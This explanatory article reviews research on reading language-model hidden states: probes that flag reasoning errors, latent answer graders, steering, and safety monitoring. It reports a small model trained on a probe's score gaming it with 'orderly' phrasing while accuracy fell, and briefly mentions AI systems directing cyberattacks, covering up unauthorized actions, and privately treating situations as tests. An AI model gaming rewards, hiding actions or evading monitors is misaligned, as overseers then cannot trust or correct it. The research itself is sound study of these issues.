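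The models' wording didn't indicate which answers were wrong either. Each of the four variants without thinking mode produced 258 chains and hedged in none of them. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models mostly chose one of the two extremes, and their answers were wrong about as often at one extreme as at the other.

Turning on thinking mode barely changed the probe's AUROC on Qwen3-4B but cut accuracy on problems with planted errors from 27.9% to 1.2%. Goel and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between hidden states and output. But the model averaged only about 90 tokens, which is very short for thinking mode, so a length limit may have stopped it before it reached an answer.

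### Three responses to the alarm

The researchers then tried three ways to respond when the probe flagged a step. The simplest adds an instruction to recheck the work. Another has the model write the previous step again and continues from the new version. The third, "branch-and-pick", samples four versions of the next step and keeps the one with the lowest error score. For Qwen2.5-3B, they report results on 65 chains with planted errors:

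| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Choose among four next steps | 4 | 1 |

The counts are too small to rank choosing among next steps against rewriting. Choosing among next steps looked safest on Llama-3.1-8B, where it corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. On Qwen, its net gain was three answers, compared with five for rewriting.

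According to the paper's abstract, re-prompting spoils about as many correct answers as it fixes wrong ones, but on Qwen it changed no answers. Sun and colleagues did slightly better with similar prompts on simple addition problems, where they fixed about one in eight flagged errors.

Rewriting the previous step reduced the share of chains that the probe flagged as erroneous from 96%–100% to 32%–39%, but accuracy didn't rise to match. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that what the probe detects isn't necessarily the cause of the wrong answers. But the models fail most of these problems even without a planted error, so removing every planted error would only return accuracy to between 23% and 31%.

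The 65 chains all contained errors, so we can't tell from them how often a false alarm would damage a sound chain. We also don't know how much the probe contributed to branch-and-pick, since a random choice among the four steps might have corrected some answers too. Generation takes about ten times as much computation with this method, so a plain vote over ten chains would be a natural alternative.

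### Choosing among finished answers

A probe's task is easier if it only has to grade complete answers. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) presents a grader of this kind, called LiLaVe. It takes the hidden states of an answer's last 16 tokens at five layers, 80 in total. A set of small decision trees scores each hidden state between 0 and 1, and the answer's grade is the average of these scores.

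To train LiLaVe, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer 1,000 questions from a benchmark at five different temperatures, then labeled each of the 5,000 answers right or wrong. The table compares LiLaVe with the summed log-probability of the answer's last tokens and with two 8-billion-parameter models trained to grade solutions. GSM-Symbolic rewrites GSM8K problems from templates, and its harder version adds two clauses to each problem.

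| AUROC | Token probability | LiLaVe | Better of two grading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| MATH500 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe clearly beats token probability, even though token probability was given the number of final tokens that worked best for it on each benchmark. LiLaVe roughly matches the grading models, which were trained on more than 250,000 examples.

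These figures can reflect question difficulty, as in many earlier experiments, so a better test is whether LiLaVe helps choose among answers to the same question. The researchers sampled up to 16 answers per question. Weighting each answer's vote by its LiLaVe score gave the best accuracy on all four benchmarks tested. The advantage over an unweighted vote was largest on MATH and slight on both versions of GSM-Symbolic, where it shrank as the number of answers grew.

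Picking the single highest-scoring answer worked less well, and did worse than a plain vote when there were many samples. With more answers, it is more likely that a wrong one gets a very high score. A vote is less affected because that answer counts only once.

LiLaVe's score can also determine when the model writes extra answers. The model first writes one answer, which is kept if its score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the model writes more answers and takes a vote. If 70% of first answers pass and the rest trigger 16 more, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 16 = 5.8 answers per question instead of 16. When the number of answers was limited, this method was more accurate on linear equations and GSM-Symbolic than ordinary voting with the same number of answers.

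The score also makes self-correction less harmful. The researchers told the model that its solution was wrong and asked for a new one. Doing this for every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, which is understandable because many of the answers were right. Doing it only for low-scoring answers raised accuracy noticeably on linear equations and the harder GSM-Symbolic problems, and slightly on the other two sets. But the best score threshold varied between benchmarks, and the published gains use the threshold that worked best on the test questions.

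Once the hidden states were available, LiLaVe graded 1,319 answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a separate grading model took nearly 20 minutes on a powerful graphics chip. But the language model still has to write the answers, and Piotrowski and colleagues estimate that the saving on writing and grading together is at most a factor of two. Extracting the hidden states can also slow generation down.

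Most of what LiLaVe detects is apparently available to another model that reads the finished answer, not only to the model that wrote it. The researchers had Llama read answers written by Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and graded them using Llama's hidden states. Across five benchmarks, the AUROC was at most 0.02 lower than with Phi's own hidden states, and on GSM-Symbolic it was 0.04 higher.

LiLaVe also needs suitable training examples. A version trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.53 on linear equations. For Gemma 2 2B on MATH, the AUROC was 0.53 even when LiLaVe was trained on the same benchmark, probably because the model got only about 5% of the problems right, which left too few correct answers to learn from.

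### Pushing the hidden states

Steering tries to improve the answer while the model is still writing it. The usual method adds a vector to a hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the direction of the push, and $\alpha$ is its strength. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced an influential version called inference-time intervention. They used probes to find attention heads whose outputs separated true from false answers, then shifted those outputs along the associated directions during generation. This made LLaMA models' answers to TruthfulQA's questions more truthful.

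Shifting the model's activations along this direction can correct its answers if the model uses the direction to produce them. But a direction can also predict an outcome without affecting it, and then shifting the activations won't correct the answer.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, 2026) found a case that looks like this. They trained a probe to predict from a problem's text how long Qwen3.5-4B would reason about it. Predicted and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.79 on held-out olympiad problems, so the probe's direction carried information about length.

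In a preregistered test, they then shifted the hidden states of 60 problems along this direction at layer 15 by two standard deviations. As expected, shifting them one way raised the length predicted from later layers by about 21%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it by about 17%.

The actual length of the reasoning didn't change. If it had followed the prediction, chains would have been 30% to 45% longer after the upward push than after the downward one. The observed difference was 0.1%, with an uncertainty interval from −9% to +12%.

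This experiment concerns expected length, not correctness, and tested only one model, at one layer and one steering strength. The probe's information was also spread over 20 to 50 directions, so steering along one of them may have left most of it unchanged. Ishraq and colleagues note that Sheng and colleagues found a direction in 2025 that did change reasoning length. The null result therefore shows that accurate decoding doesn't guarantee control, but it doesn't rule control out.

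### Directions built with the answer key

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports much larger effects. It extends the earlier patching experiments on GSM8K to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, dates and film recommendations.

For each question, they copied states from the written chain, one at a time, into a prompt that asked for only the answer, and compared the result with the answer key. They averaged the states that led to the right answer to get $c^+$ and the others to get $c^-$. The question's direction is

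$$d = c^+ - 0.5 \, c^-$$

Subtracting half of $c^-$ reduces what the two averages share and emphasizes how they differ. If $c^+$ is (3, 1) and $c^-$ is (3, −1), the result is (1.5, 1.5), so the second number, where the averages differ, is now as large as the first, where they agree. The researchers then turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along $d$, without changing its length, and let the model continue.

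| Average accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Written chain | 69 | 77 |
| Direct answer, question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |
| Direct answer, turned towards $c^-$ | 9 | 16 |

With its own direction, the model wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with about 200 or more in an ordinary chain. When the direct answer and the written chain were both wrong, using the direction gave the right answer 64% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

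These numbers don't count as correction, because building the direction requires already knowing the answer. The answer key decides which states go into $c^+$. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "True", these are the states that make the model write "True", and their average would do the same. The same procedure with a wrong answer key might produce a direction towards the wrong answer. Consistent with this explanation, turning the state towards $c^-$ lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%, well below chance on many of these tasks.

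Arithmetic is more interesting because the model can't just pick between two words. On GSM8K, Llama wrote short calculations after the push, averaging 39 tokens, and was about as accurate as with its 179-token chains. The push may have prompted it to calculate briefly instead of guessing a number. This would save tokens, but it wouldn't show that the answer had been in the hidden state.

Mehrafarin and Konstas looked for a version of the method that doesn't need the answer key at test time. Using an average direction for each task gave no gain, even on the questions used to build it. They also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt, but accuracy stayed at the same level as with the direct prompt alone.

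### When the probe's score becomes the reward

A more ambitious use of a probe is to reward a model for hidden states that the probe scores as correct. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, compares this with other uses of the same probe. The project used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, on Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 62 from 97, 11 and 46 with 97 − 46 + 11. A program can check every answer.

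They first trained the model in the ordinary way, with rewards from that program. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.98 on 406 held-out puzzles.

The probe worked well for choosing answers. Picking the attempt it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. In a model three times as large, the gain was 8.6 points.

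The probe could also recover right answers that the model had replaced. A fault in the test setup often let the model keep writing after its first answer, and in 490 chains it changed a right answer to a wrong one. A related probe gave the right answers an average score of 0.86 and the later wrong ones 0.15, so the hidden states at the wrong answer held no obvious trace of the earlier right one. But the scores at the two positions could still be compared, and using the probe to choose an answer within each chain raised accuracy from 57.4% to 66.1%, close to the 67.1% that a perfect choice would give.

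Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy. In 97 partly written chains, accuracy was 57.7% without steering and between 51.5% and 59.8% with it, depending on the strength. Steering in random directions gave similar results.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the only reward in 100 steps of further training. They tried this on two versions of the model, from before and after its training with the checking program.

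| | Already trained with the program | Not yet trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's average score | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.47 → 0.99 |
| Accuracy logged during training | 57% → 32% | 30% → 17% |
| Accuracy of first answers in a later test | 55.0% → 23.6% | 29.0% → 7.3% |

The model learned to score well on the probe while getting worse at the puzzles. The project's main reported figure, a 25-point fall, comes from the training log. The later test of first answers shows a 31-point fall.

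The wording of the reasoning chains suggests how this happened. In the probe's original training data, right answers more often followed orderly reasoning with phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". The share of chains with at least three of seven such features rose from 15% in the model trained with the program to 100% in one of the models trained on the probe. The features' correlation with correctness fell from 0.32 to almost zero. Given 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, that probe-trained model proposed (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number once but equals 84.

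This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimize for it. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented a similar pattern with reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. The probe experiment shows that the pattern can also occur with a score taken from the model's own hidden states, but it covered only one very small model, one type of puzzle and one training algorithm. A probe trained on right and wrong solutions in the same style might be harder to exploit, but the students didn't try this.

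They also report that training on the probe's score made its direction "partly causal", because steering along it now gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than a random push of the same strength. Most of that gap came from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while steering along the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. The test again used only about 97 chains.

Two milder uses of the probe in training avoided the collapse. In one, the reward was the program's score multiplied by the probe's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training with the program alone. In the other, the program still supplied the reward, but the model learned only from the four attempts out of eight that the probe scored highest. Accuracy was 59.8%. Neither gain was statistically significant when the researchers counted each puzzle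 once. Both methods need a program that can check answers, so they don't help on tasks where a probe's score is the only signal.

### Monitoring

A monitor only needs to read the hidden states, because a person or another system can decide what to do with its warning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this use is becoming more urgent at Anthropic because models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Their text may therefore reveal less of what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning chains of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

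Lindsey also wants to use hidden states to investigate incidents, such as those in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Explaining such behavior often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool for reading hidden states. One copy of a language model turns a hidden state into a written description, another copy tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes suggested that the model represented a situation as a test when its output didn't mention this.

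The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Such checks are practical when auditing selected cases but much harder when monitoring every conversation.

A monitor for rare problems also needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a serious problem, and a monitor catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Anthropic's work in this area targets unwanted behavior, not wrong steps in a calculation, so it is no evidence that a similar tool could reliably catch the error in the milk problem.
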